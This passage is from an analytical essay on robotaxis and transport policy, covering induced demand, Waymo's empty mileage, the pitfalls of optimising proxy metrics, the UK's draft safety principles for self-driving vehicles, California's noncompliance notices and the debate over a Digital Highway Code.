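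| 10 | 7 | Those worth 13 and 9 | 20 km |
| 6 | 5 | All three | 30 km |

Distance and emissions triple although the car, the route, the speed and the fare are the same throughout.

After subtracting the cost of each trip, the passenger also gains 1 in the first row, 8 in the second and 13 in the third. The trip worth 6 contributes only 1 of that 13. If its pollution and delay harm other people by more than 1, people as a whole would be better off without it. A charge of 2 per trip would raise the cost in the last row from 5 to 7, so the passenger would skip that trip but still take the other two. Gilbert therefore says the model could support carbon pricing or fares that rise with demand.

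As he acknowledges, the model leaves out changes in traffic conditions. If the extra trips slowed traffic so that each trip took 45 minutes, the cost in the last row would be 6.5, and the passenger would again skip the trip worth 6. Congestion therefore limits induced demand to some extent, but it also delays everyone else.

A team led by Mustapha Harb tested the idea by lending households a chauffeur to stand in for an automated car of their own. The chauffeur could run errands or drive home with nobody else in the car. In an early trial with 13 households in the San Francisco Bay Area, the distance driven rose by 83%. In a larger trial with 43 households around Sacramento, it rose by 60%, with over half of the increase from trips with no passenger, and the number of trips by public transport fell by 70%. Both increases are in the direction the condition predicts, but the chauffeurs were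 free and stayed for only a week or so, which probably encouraged people to use them more. A robotaxi passenger pays for every ride, so robotaxis should have a smaller effect on trips.

### What robotaxis have added so far

Gilbert's formula counts the length of each trip but not the distance a robotaxi drives to reach its next passenger. The best public evidence on that distance comes from California, where companies report monthly mileage to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyses about 1,000 days of Waymo's reports, which list separately the miles driven with a passenger, the miles driven to a pick-up and the other empty miles. Passengers were on board for 36% of the distance in the first month of commercial service and for about 55% to 57% from the middle of 2025. Abdelhalim also found, according to Streetsblog California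 (2026), that the average empty time between trips fell from 28 minutes in 2023 to 18 minutes, probably because a larger fleet is more likely to have a car nearby.

This improvement seems to have stalled while the service kept growing. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo provided 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state. Its cars still drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

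Whether that is a lot depends on the comparison. A report by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans, which Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026) describes, found that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, while Uber, Lyft and similar services in New York drive 0.49. For each passenger mile, a Waymo therefore covers 1.71 miles and an Uber 1.49, a difference of 14.8%. (The article calls this a 14.8% higher rate of empty driving, but empty driving alone is 45% higher.)

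Waymo reasonably objects that New York is much denser than California, so the next passenger is usually closer. In Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), the company's manager for policy research says that about 40% of ride-hailing miles in general are empty. That is 0.67 empty miles per passenger mile, close to Waymo's own figure. In *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?*, Young, Allen and Wang (2026) estimate that a third of ride-hailing distance in Toronto is empty, or 0.5 empty kilometres per passenger kilometre, much as in New York. Waymo's cars may well drive no more empty miles per passenger mile than human-driven ride-hailing cars on the same streets.

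That defence compares robotaxis only with other taxis. At California's rate of empty driving, robotaxis drive 171 miles to carry passengers 100 miles. If those passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber in New York, traffic grows by 22 miles. If they would have driven themselves, it grows by 71. If they would have walked, stayed at home or caught a bus that was running anyway, it grows by all 171. With the same rate of empty driving, the three trips in Gilbert's example would total 51 km instead of 30.

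Nobody has good figures on which of these trips robotaxis replace. Clewlow and Mishra, at the University of California, Davis, surveyed people in seven American cities about human-driven ride-hailing between 2014 and 2016. They estimated that 49% to 61% of ride-hailing trips would otherwise have been made on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, or not made at all. Users also took the bus about 6% less often. The Off the Kuff blog post *SMU "studies" the effect of robotaxis on Dallas/Fort Worth traffic* quotes a news report that a study from the same university linked the growth of ride-hailing and automated vehicles to lower public transport use. This is thin evidence about robotaxis, which people may use differently from human-driven ride-hailing.

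The Hunter College report estimates that 2,000 robotaxis in New York would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day if they replaced no existing taxi trips, and far fewer if they gradually replaced Uber and Lyft. Both estimates depend heavily on parking. In California, robotaxis spend about 58% of their empty time parked. If New York had room for them to park only 25% of the time, they would drive about 62,000 more miles a day.

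Waymo wants to reduce empty driving by letting its cars wait at the kerb. In modelling that Waymo requested, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Irvine campuses found that this reduced empty miles by more than 60%. That saving can't simply be applied to today's figure of 0.71, because Waymo's cars in California already park for much of their empty time. Waymo also argues that it has a strong reason to cut empty driving because it pays for each mile, whereas Uber's drivers bear that cost themselves. Waymo does pay for the electricity and tyres, but it doesn't pay for the delays its empty cars cause to other traffic, such as buses.

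Both sides have an interest in the argument. Open Plans campaigns against car traffic and shares a parent company with Streetsblog, and Waymo sells rides. The mileage is not in dispute, but California publishes it only as monthly totals, in heavily redacted form, so outsiders cannot tell whether the empty miles are driven on crowded streets in the late afternoon or on quiet ones overnight.

The choice of measure can hide empty driving. Our World in Data (2025) publishes a chart of Californian robotaxi travel in passenger miles, so three people sharing a 5-mile ride count as 15 passenger miles. The chart excludes empty cars, as stated in its notes. Passenger miles are a reasonable way to show how much people use the service, but the chart would look the same if Waymo's empty mileage doubled.

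Whether a forecast for the whole road network looks good also depends on the measure. According to Off the Kuff, a team led by Southern Methodist University and Texas A&M ran 25 simulations of traffic around Dallas and Fort Worth in 2045. Delays fell by up to 33% when every vehicle was driverless. But the model assumes that many more people will have moved to distant suburbs, partly because driving there has become more convenient. This future looks like a success if judged by level of service, but could easily look like a failure if judged by vehicle miles travelled.

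### A score that rewards slower trips

Gilbert knows his measures are crude, but argues that "it is better to consider a simplistic proxy" for an externality than to ignore the externality. His measure of access to food is a fair test of this claim, because he admits it could go wrong.

The measure concerns food deserts, which are districts where healthy food is hard to reach. It assumes that people will go to a shop with good food if the trip takes only a little longer than the trip to the nearest bad food. Each home scores 1 if the extra time is below some limit and 0 if it isn't. Suppose that the limit is 10 minutes, and that one home is 20 minutes from a supermarket and 8 from a takeaway. The extra time is 12 minutes, so the home scores 0. Routing software that tries to raise the score has several ways to do it:

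| What the software changes | Time to supermarket | Time to takeaway | Extra time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 min | 8 min | 12 min | 0 |
| Quicker trips to the supermarket | 17 min | 8 min | 9 min | 1 |
| Slower trips to the takeaway | 20 min | 11 min | 9 min | 1 |
| Slower trips to both | 30 min | 21 min | 9 min | 1 |

Only one of these changes helps anybody get to the supermarket. In the last row, the household takes 50% longer to reach it but still gets the maximum score. Gilbert mentions that the software might make unhealthy food very hard to reach, and that people might find this paternalistic. He thinks this concern calls for careful design and consultation but is no reason to abandon the idea.

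A designer could quickly fix this fault by counting a home only if the supermarket is within, say, 18 minutes. The second row would then score 1 and all the others 0. But someone has to notice the fault first, and that is much harder in a city with half a million homes than in a table with four rows. There, the software might raise the total by slightly delaying thousands of trips to takeaways.

A crude proxy is better than none if people use it to look for problems. A map of homes that score 0 would tell a city where to investigate, and small errors in the map would leave nobody worse off. When software optimises the proxy, a lot depends on whether the easiest way to raise the score also serves the proxy's purpose. Level of service was also a crude proxy, and the easiest way to protect a grade was often to widen the road or build somewhere else. For decades, California would have been better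 off with no grade at all in its environmental reviews. Vehicle miles travelled is hardly more sophisticated, but a developer who wants to reduce it will usually look for a site near shops and stations, which is what the legislature intended.

### Effects outside the model

Such measures miss things for systematic reasons. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five traps for computer scientists who try to build a social value such as fairness into software. Two of them apply closely to transport.

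The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system in which the value is supposed to hold. An engineer who grades a junction looks only at the junction, and so leaves out the extra driving from the farmland and the people on the bus. A robotaxi company that minimises its passengers' waiting time looks only at its passengers. Gilbert's six categories are an attempt to include more of the system, but any model has to leave something out, as the food model does with people who cook.

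The ripple-effect trap is a failure to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people already in the system. Gilbert's short-term measure for an open-air market illustrates this. He proposes counting the average number of shops each pedestrian visits, assuming that passing cars make people stop and wait. Suppose that ten people visit an average of four shops each. As traffic gets worse, eight of them stop coming, and the two who remain visit five shops each regardless of traffic. The average has risen from four to five, even though the market has lost most of its trade.

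Gilbert's long-term measure would detect this, because it counts the people who still think the market worth visiting. His long-term models are meant to deal with ripple effects, and they do so better than most engineering work on these vehicles, but they hold people's preferences fixed. The condition for induced trips treats the value of each trip as given, but somebody who moves 40 km out of town because the commute has become pleasant will soon have friends, a school and a dentist there. Trips that used to be worth nothing to them will then be worth a great deal, and no measurement taken before the move could have found those new values.

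### Adding the scores together

An index's rankings can also depend on how it combines its components. Suppose a city scores two routing plans from 0 to 1 on access to jobs and on clean air, as the Human Development Index scores countries on its components. Plan A gets 0.9 for access and 0.3 for air, and plan B gets 0.6 and 0.55. The ordinary average is 0.60 for A and 0.575 for B, so A ranks higher. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, is 0.52 for A and 0.57 for B, so B ranks higher. Both calculations weight access and air equally, but under the geometric mean an excellent score makes up less for a bad one.

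The United Nations made this change to the Human Development Index in 2010, when it switched from the ordinary average to the geometric mean. The economist Martin Ravallion then calculated that, with the new formula, the United Nations had unintentionally valued an extra year of life expectancy at about half a dollar of annual income in Zimbabwe and nearly 9,000 dollars in the richest countries.

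Economists call the general difficulty the index number problem, which Gilbert describes as the question of how an index relates to the standard of living it is supposed to represent. He quotes the economist Sanjay Reddy, who holds that the choice of measure must ultimately rest on a judgement about how to evaluate people's lives. Even relying on what people say they want is such a judgement. Gilbert concedes that his proposal takes its standards from neighbouring fields such as transport planning and environmental engineering, and leaves it to experts to reconsider them.

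That is a larger concession than it may seem, because the measures can conflict. Besides his own formulas, Gilbert lists well over a hundred existing measures that developers could use, including level of service and vehicle miles travelled. The flats by the station did well on one of those two and badly on the other. For some measures, it isn't even clear whether a high score is good. One of Gilbert's long-term housing measures is how far neighbours agree about the importance of education. A high score might mean a close community or a segregated one, and he compares the model to Thomas Schelling's work on how segregation arises. Anyone including this score in an index has to decide whether to add or subtract it.

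Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, explain why more data would not settle such questions. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where the right standard exists and a system could learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where nobody has yet agreed on a standard. For the second case they borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options are on a par if they matter about equally but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Chang calls a decision between such options a hard choice.

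Two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Suppose a fleet can send its cars at night down a residential street, which gets hospital cleaners home 10 minutes sooner, or around it, which lets the residents sleep, and that someone who has thought about it carefully can't say either plan is better. If the plans were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better plan, so getting the cleaners home 11 minutes sooner would settle the choice. Most people would find the choice just as hard as before. The plans were therefore not equal, and there is no exact exchange rate between sleep and minutes to measure.

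Some philosophers reject this argument and say that the person is only unsure which plan is better, or that "better" is a vague word. An engineer can stay neutral, because the practical result is similar. The routing software needs an exchange rate, and surveys of the cleaners and residents will not produce a single one. Dobbe and colleagues add that the choice becomes political when many people are involved, because their interests and power differ. They want developers to commit explicitly to whom a system should serve, and to treat dissent as useful feedback that the specification may be wrong.

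This is good advice about procedure, but it doesn't produce the weights. After the consultation, somebody still has to choose the number that goes into the software, and the residents who lost the argument will be awake at night. The theory does rule out defending that number as a measurement, so a company could not tell those residents that the data had shown their sleep to be worth less.

### Whether a fleet may steer a city

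The obvious objection to Gilbert's programme is that a taxi company isn't responsible for any of this. Voters never asked Waymo to improve people's diets or decide which shopping streets should prosper. A fleet operator also lacks much of the power it would need, because it can change routes and fares but not bus timetables, land-use rules or the number of parking spaces. Waymo's manager makes a similar point about empty driving when she argues that policy rather than physics limits kerb space.

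Gilbert agrees that companies should not "dictate public policy unilaterally", but argues that a fleet affects the city whatever it does. Software that only minimises travel time still sends customers to some streets and traffic past some bedrooms. He says that if people don't decide together on the trade-off for local businesses, the result will be arbitrary or the company will decide it in private. For example, he says that a large fleet that has learned which roads are quickest will wear potholes into them, and the public will pay for the repairs.

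He therefore wants a public commission to set the limits. Beyond a certain size, a fleet would become a common carrier, a business legally required to serve everyone on fair terms, as railways and telephone companies have been. The commission would decide how much congestion, pollution and road damage is acceptable, and the company could optimise as it liked within those limits. If it exceeded them, it would be liable for the damage, including to people who never use its cars. In 2022 he said more bluntly that fleets would probably have to become public utilities or answer to public officials.

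The reply deals with the question of legitimacy better than the question of power. A commission can require a company to keep within a limit on empty miles, but it can't require the company to make up for a bus route the city has cut. Gilbert's proposal may also be more complicated than some of the problems require. Open Plans suggests a fee on vehicle miles, which would require no index and no agreement about diets. At California's rate of empty driving, a fee of 50 cents a mile would add about 86 cents to each mile a robotaxi passenger travels, but only 50 cents to each mile someone drives alone in their own car. The fee would give the company a reason to cut empty miles, in addition to saving on running costs, and the company could decide how to do it.

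The details of such a fee matter. When New York began charging vehicles to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025, it charged taxis and ride-hailing companies for each passenger trip. An empty robotaxi circling the block would pay nothing extra under such a charge. Somebody also has to choose the 50 cents, which puts a price on delay and noise and raises the index number problem again on a smaller scale. But a city council can debate one price in public and change it the next year if traffic gets worse. That would be harder to do with the weights in a company's routing software, and impossible if the public sees only monthly totals of the miles, as in California now.

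## General standards of driving and who applies them

Legislators can avoid quantifying every trade-off by requiring drivers to meet a general standard, such as driving with due care, and letting a court decide afterwards whether they did. Lawyers distinguish such standards from rules, which fix the answer in advance. A driver doing 34 in a 30 zone has broken a rule even if the road is empty. Somebody has to apply a standard to the facts, usually after the event. Driving at 28 past a school in fog, for example, may well fall short of due care even though it breaks no speed limit.

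### What a standard leaves to the engineer

A standard covers cases that nobody foresaw. When a court decides whether a driver passed the delivery van with due care, it can consider the oncoming car, the courier and the rain, even if legislators never listed them.

The drawback of a general standard is that drivers can't always tell beforehand what it requires. In the late 1990s Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars, only a duty to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. A police officer cited Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour. The state's Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1998 because the law didn't give drivers fair warning of how fast was too fast, and Montana went back to numerical limits.

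Engineers could make the same complaint with more justification. Human drivers learn what due care means from lessons, a test and years of practice, but a developer has to turn it into a minimum distance before the car's first trip. Court decisions are of limited help, because a judge who finds that a driver pulled out carelessly with an oncoming car 60 metres away has no reason to decide whether 100 metres would have been enough.

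The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing for situations that come up often. By that reasoning, automated driving needs more rules, because a large fleet may pass thousands of stopped vans a day. If the law contains only a standard, the company chooses the threshold for all those cars, and that threshold stays in use until a regulator or a court objects.

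### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law already judges human drivers against the standard of a competent and careful driver. Driving is careless if it falls below that standard, and dangerous if it falls far below it and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Inexperience does not lower the standard, and in a 1971 negligence case the Court of Appeal held a learner to the same standard as an experienced driver.

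The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses this benchmark to determine which vehicles may drive themselves. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker designed or adapted it so that a feature lets it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so Parliament accepted that an authorised vehicle might occasionally break a rule.

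The Secretary of State for Transport applies the test before authorising a vehicle, and must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. Ministers must write that statement with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and will make roads safer. A minister must therefore take a standard that courts use to judge one journey after it has happened and apply it to all of a vehicle's future journeys.

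The Department for Transport opened a consultation on a draft statement of principles in June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit. The final principles may differ from the draft.

There were several candidates for the benchmark. During their review of the law, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed three: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and the average driver. To see how far apart these are, suppose that nine tenths of all driving is careful and has 1 crash per million miles, while the other tenth, by people who are drunk, tired or distracted, has 11. The average is then 2. If other people cause half of the careful drivers' crashes, a driver who never caused one would have 0.5. An automated fleet with 1.5 crashes per million miles would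 beat the average driver and fail the other two benchmarks. (These figures are invented. Real crash records don't sort drivers by how careful they usually are.)

Everyone who answered the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. When a previous government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

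The new draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The department argues that a higher standard has no measurable definition, would exceed international requirements and would delay the safety benefits. The crash-rate evidence suggests that delay is a serious concern. But the department's own standard has the same measurement problem, because the department concedes that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving.

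### Why the draft contains no number

Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against one, mainly because the evidence would arrive too late. Britain has no large automated fleet yet, and a minister has to decide on a vehicle before it has a collision record on British roads. British roads have about five deaths per billion vehicle miles, so by the RAND method a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That is more than twice the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The department also points out that collision rates vary by road type and that problems with some police forces' data make local comparisons unreliable.

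It therefore proposes to assess behaviour, on the grounds that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be about as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. A driving test works for people because someone who handles roundabouts and pedestrians well can usually also recognise a closed lane. Software may pass the same test and still drive into one. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the examiners' framework for automated vehicles, initially to assess commercial pilot schemes, and it will need to include situations that human candidates rarely get wrong.

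The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more specific benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems. It would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An engineer still can't derive a passing distance from this definition, but assessors can find some drivers who meet it and ask them.

### What the public takes the phrase to mean

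The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle. Participants questioned an expert, sorted scenarios and discussed what evidence would convince them. Workshops like these show how people reason but not how many hold each view.

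Participants found "careful and competent" ambiguous but accepted it more readily once they understood it meant better than the average driver. They described it in terms of behaviour such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed. In Norfolk they emphasised speed and limited visibility, and in the city they talked more about pedestrians. Many drivers thought most people already drive this way, but many non-drivers, who said they feel unsafe on the roads, disagreed.

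They seldom mentioned casualty figures, perhaps because few people know them. In a survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. DG Cities, a consultancy, also helped run the workshops.

When participants considered particular crashes, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. If the public judges real crashes the same way, a fleet could meet the standard on average and still seem to fail it whenever someone is hurt.

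The researchers recommended concrete criteria to make clear that the benchmark matches only "the very best drivers". The consultation describes a lower standard, a driver better than an average that includes drunk and distracted people. Under the invented figures above, the department's standard would be about 1 crash per million miles, and the researchers' would be fewer. If officials use the same phrase for both standards, they are likely to approve cars that some of the public thought the phrase excluded.

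### The ten draft principles

Under the draft, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. use the road in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code;
2. maintain control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably, and signal its intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
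7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. take account of the territory where it operates.

The duty in the first principle includes complying with speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions such as roadworks, and the draft lists no exceptions. This causes little trouble in the case of the delivery van, because the Highway Code itself lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is necessary and the road is clear. The engineer still has to decide what counts as necessary and clear.

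It is harder to apply to the child who runs into the road beside an empty pavement. Traffic law forbids driving on the pavement, but under the third principle the vehicle should act to avoid or minimise harm. The draft doesn't rank the principles. Ministers need only have regard to them, so a vehicle that broke one for a good reason could still pass. That flexibility helps the person judging the vehicle, but the developer still has to decide whether to program it to swerve onto the pavement.

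The same duty covers the Code's advice and its legal requirements alike. For instance, the Code advises drivers to avoid mounting the kerb when they make way for an ambulance. A human driver may decide to mount it anyway because a particular ambulance needs the room, but a cautious developer could treat the advice as a ban.

Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use comparable places and British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the traffic rules. Waymo's comparisons with average American drivers would not meet this condition, however good the results.

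The department left several subjects out of its ten principles. It considers the ability to drive without human monitoring implicit in the rest, and prefers to address cyber security and explainability elsewhere. It would also leave seat belts, software updates and cooperation with investigators to other parts of the regulatory scheme, such as the conditions attached to an authorisation. None of the principles mentions congestion, empty running or kerb space. The first could indirectly cover a car that waited behind the van all afternoon, since that might be driving without reasonable consideration for others, which is an offence in Britain. But a fleet that drove lawfully and doubled the traffic on a street would not obviously breach any of the principles.

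Once vehicles are in use, the Secretary of State must monitor them and publish a yearly report on how far their performance is consistent with the principles. The department has not yet chosen the measures. In its earlier call for evidence, which drew 80 responses, several respondents wanted companies to report every incident, including near misses, because companies might otherwise hide minor ones or their cars might not detect them. The department's summary of the responses also records requests for a definition of a near miss. No disability group was among the 65 organisations that replied, although the principles are supposed to protect disabled people.

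### The UNECE regulation and the safety case

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations many countries use, has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems. In June 2026 it was still awaiting adoption, and the British government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The draft too requires systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers must show that their systems are free from unreasonable risk.

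They would do so partly through a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A manufacturer might claim that its car passes stopped vehicles safely. The argument could be that the car pulls out only when oncoming traffic is at least 149 metres away, and that its sensors reliably detect vehicles at that distance. The evidence might be thousands of simulated passes, checked against trials on a track and on real roads. Authorities would also examine the testing methods and the company's system for managing safety, including how it monitors its cars in service.

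In a safety case, engineers propose their own target and defend it. techUK, a trade association for the technology industry, prefers this approach because it thinks no single metric can work for every automated vehicle in every operational design domain. It adds that people in different places may understand "careful and competent" differently. The weakness is that the company selects the evidence. Some respondents to the British call for evidence complained about relying on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and people at the workshops said they distrusted information from manufacturers. Unless an authority has the staff and data to rerun some of the simulations itself, it can check little more than whether the argument is consistent.

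International approval is also hard to combine with traffic law, which is national. An older UNECE regulation on automated lane-keeping systems requires them to follow the traffic rules of the country where they are driving, but does not set those rules out. A manufacturer could therefore prove once that its car brakes well, but would need separate evidence that it can handle a British mini-roundabout. Britain plans to test whether a vehicle can drive legally on its roads at the authorisation stage, which follows technical approval.

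### San Bruno and the notice of noncompliance

In September 2025, police officers in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They pulled it over and found nobody in the driver's seat. "Since there was no human driver, a ticket couldn't be issued," the police department said, as quoted in Jacobs's *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. The traffic rule was clear, but state law required officers to cite a licensed person, which left no one to hold responsible for the violation. The officers told Waymo about the error instead.

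Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to an automated vehicle's manufacturer. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews the incident, investigates if necessary, and decides what the company must correct. If the company can't correct the fault, or its cars keep repeating it, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit, the Los Angeles Times reports. According to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026), companies must report the details within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases.

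A notice can achieve more than a ticket because the cars share their software. If one car makes an illegal U-turn at a junction, the others would probably do the same there, and a single correction could stop them all. Phil Koopman told Speedway Media that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but a record of violations lets the department act on patterns.

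To do that, the department would need to compare notices with miles driven, because a growing fleet will collect more notices even if its driving improves. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per mile was falling. The department would also need to check separately for repeated mistakes. The notices will cover only what officers happen to see.

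It is too early to say whether notices change how the cars drive. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor, told CBS News that they are the only way to force companies to do better, while State Senator Dave Cortese expected little change in the short term. Speedway Media wrote in August that California had started issuing citations, but the incident it describes is the San Bruno stop from the previous year.

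The department's strongest action since then, the freeway ban of November 2026, doesn't settle the question, because CBS News does not report that police notices played any part in it. The department found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions". Both phrases are standards, and they allowed officials to act within days, without waiting for anybody to define a construction zone. But Waymo's engineers have to guess how many closed lanes their cars must avoid, and in what light and weather, to satisfy the department. Publishing a list of test scenes would remove the guesswork, but the company could then tune its software to the list.

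### The dispute over a Digital Highway Code

Some engineers would prefer to replace much of this judgement with rules written in advance. In 2019, John McDermid, a software safety researcher at the University of York, and colleagues including Koopman proposed a Digital Highway Code. Their complete public code would specify when a car may cross the centre line, mount the pavement or drive through a junction with defective lights.

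Under the proposal, every company would work from the same answers, regulators could test for them, and anyone could read them and object. Developers also would not have to invent exceptions that a court might reject years later.

Tennant and colleagues, by contrast, warn that software would merge the layers of road rules into one, make flexible rules rigid and standardise local practices. They also fear that a code written for automated cars would end up applying to everyone else. They quote an Intel editorial which suggested that digitised principles of cautious driving might become a "formal, enforceable and binding contract".

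Hardening rules can make roads safer. Flexible enforcement of speed limits has mostly benefited people who speed, and Tennant and colleagues cite an estimate that technology preventing virtually all speeding could halve the number of fatal accidents in Britain. A fixed minimum distance for overtaking cyclists would also protect them better than leaving each driver to judge how much room is enough. Flexibility is worth keeping where it helps people at risk, such as by letting a driver swerve around a child.

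A digital code could avoid some flattening by labeling each rule as "must" or "should" and varying its numbers by town or type of road. But the labels don't specify how much delay justifies ignoring a piece of advice, so somebody still has to choose a weight or a ranking for the planner to use. If the code leaves that choice open, companies will make it privately, as they do now. All three effects are likely with or without a public code, because any fleet has to run on software, but a public code would at least let people see what had been flattened.

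The hardest question is what happens when a car follows the code and still hurts somebody. Suppose the code allows a car to pass the van when 150 metres of road are clear, and the car does so on black ice. If following the code guaranteed that the company had done nothing wrong, the injured person would bear the loss caused by the missing exception. If it guaranteed nothing, developers would still not know in advance whether they would be found at fault. As a compromise, courts could treat a digital code as evidence, as they do the printed Code's advice, but make the final test whether the car drove as a careful and competent driver would. Engineers would then have a number to build to in ordinary conditions, and a court could still decide that 150 metres was not enough on ice. Such a code would not be the complete one that McDermid and colleagues asked for.

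### Revising the standard as fleets change

Some of the numbers that developers or officials choose will turn out to be wrong, and reviewing incidents is the most direct way to find them. The British Act provides for inspectors who investigate without assigning blame. Many respondents to the call for evidence supported this because it encourages companies to share what they learn. For this to work, companies have to report minor events as well as crashes, and inspectors have to establish whether the car failed to follow a sound specification or followed a bad one. Someone must also check whether the fix worked, since Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones again after the company's corrections.

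Incident reviews are less useful for trade-offs that never cause a crash, such as how long a car should hold up a bus before crossing the line. Public deliberation suits these better, if organisers give people a real choice. Engineers could use answers to whether a car should wait 30 seconds or two minutes behind the van, if the question states the effects on the courier and the bus passengers. A general question about whether cars should be considerate will produce agreement but no guidance. The organisers need to include people who don't drive, as the British workshops did, and officials need to commit beforehand to explaining what they did with the answers.

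Gilbert and several colleagues proposed a third method in 2022, the reward report. This document records what a learning system optimises, why its designers chose that aim, what side effects they expect and how they will watch for them. The designers update it whenever they change the system, so readers can trace the changes. The team wrote sample reports for several systems, including a chatbot and traffic-control software.

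For the delivery van, an early entry might record a line penalty that makes cars go round the van only if doing so saves more than 100 seconds. A later entry might record that buses were getting stuck behind the waiting cars, so the company had halved the penalty to lower the threshold to 50 seconds. A bus operator who read that entry could ask for a threshold of 30 seconds.

The value of such reports depends on the company's candour, so a regulator would need the power to demand them, compare their predictions with how the cars drive, and order changes. Companies will object that the weights are trade secrets, and some systems learn by imitating drivers and have no explicit weights to publish. Reports on those systems could still describe the training data, the tests and the behaviour the designers intended. Reports would also need to appear before the software updates they describe. Otherwise,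 the bus operator would be commenting on a threshold that every car in the fleet had already been using for months.
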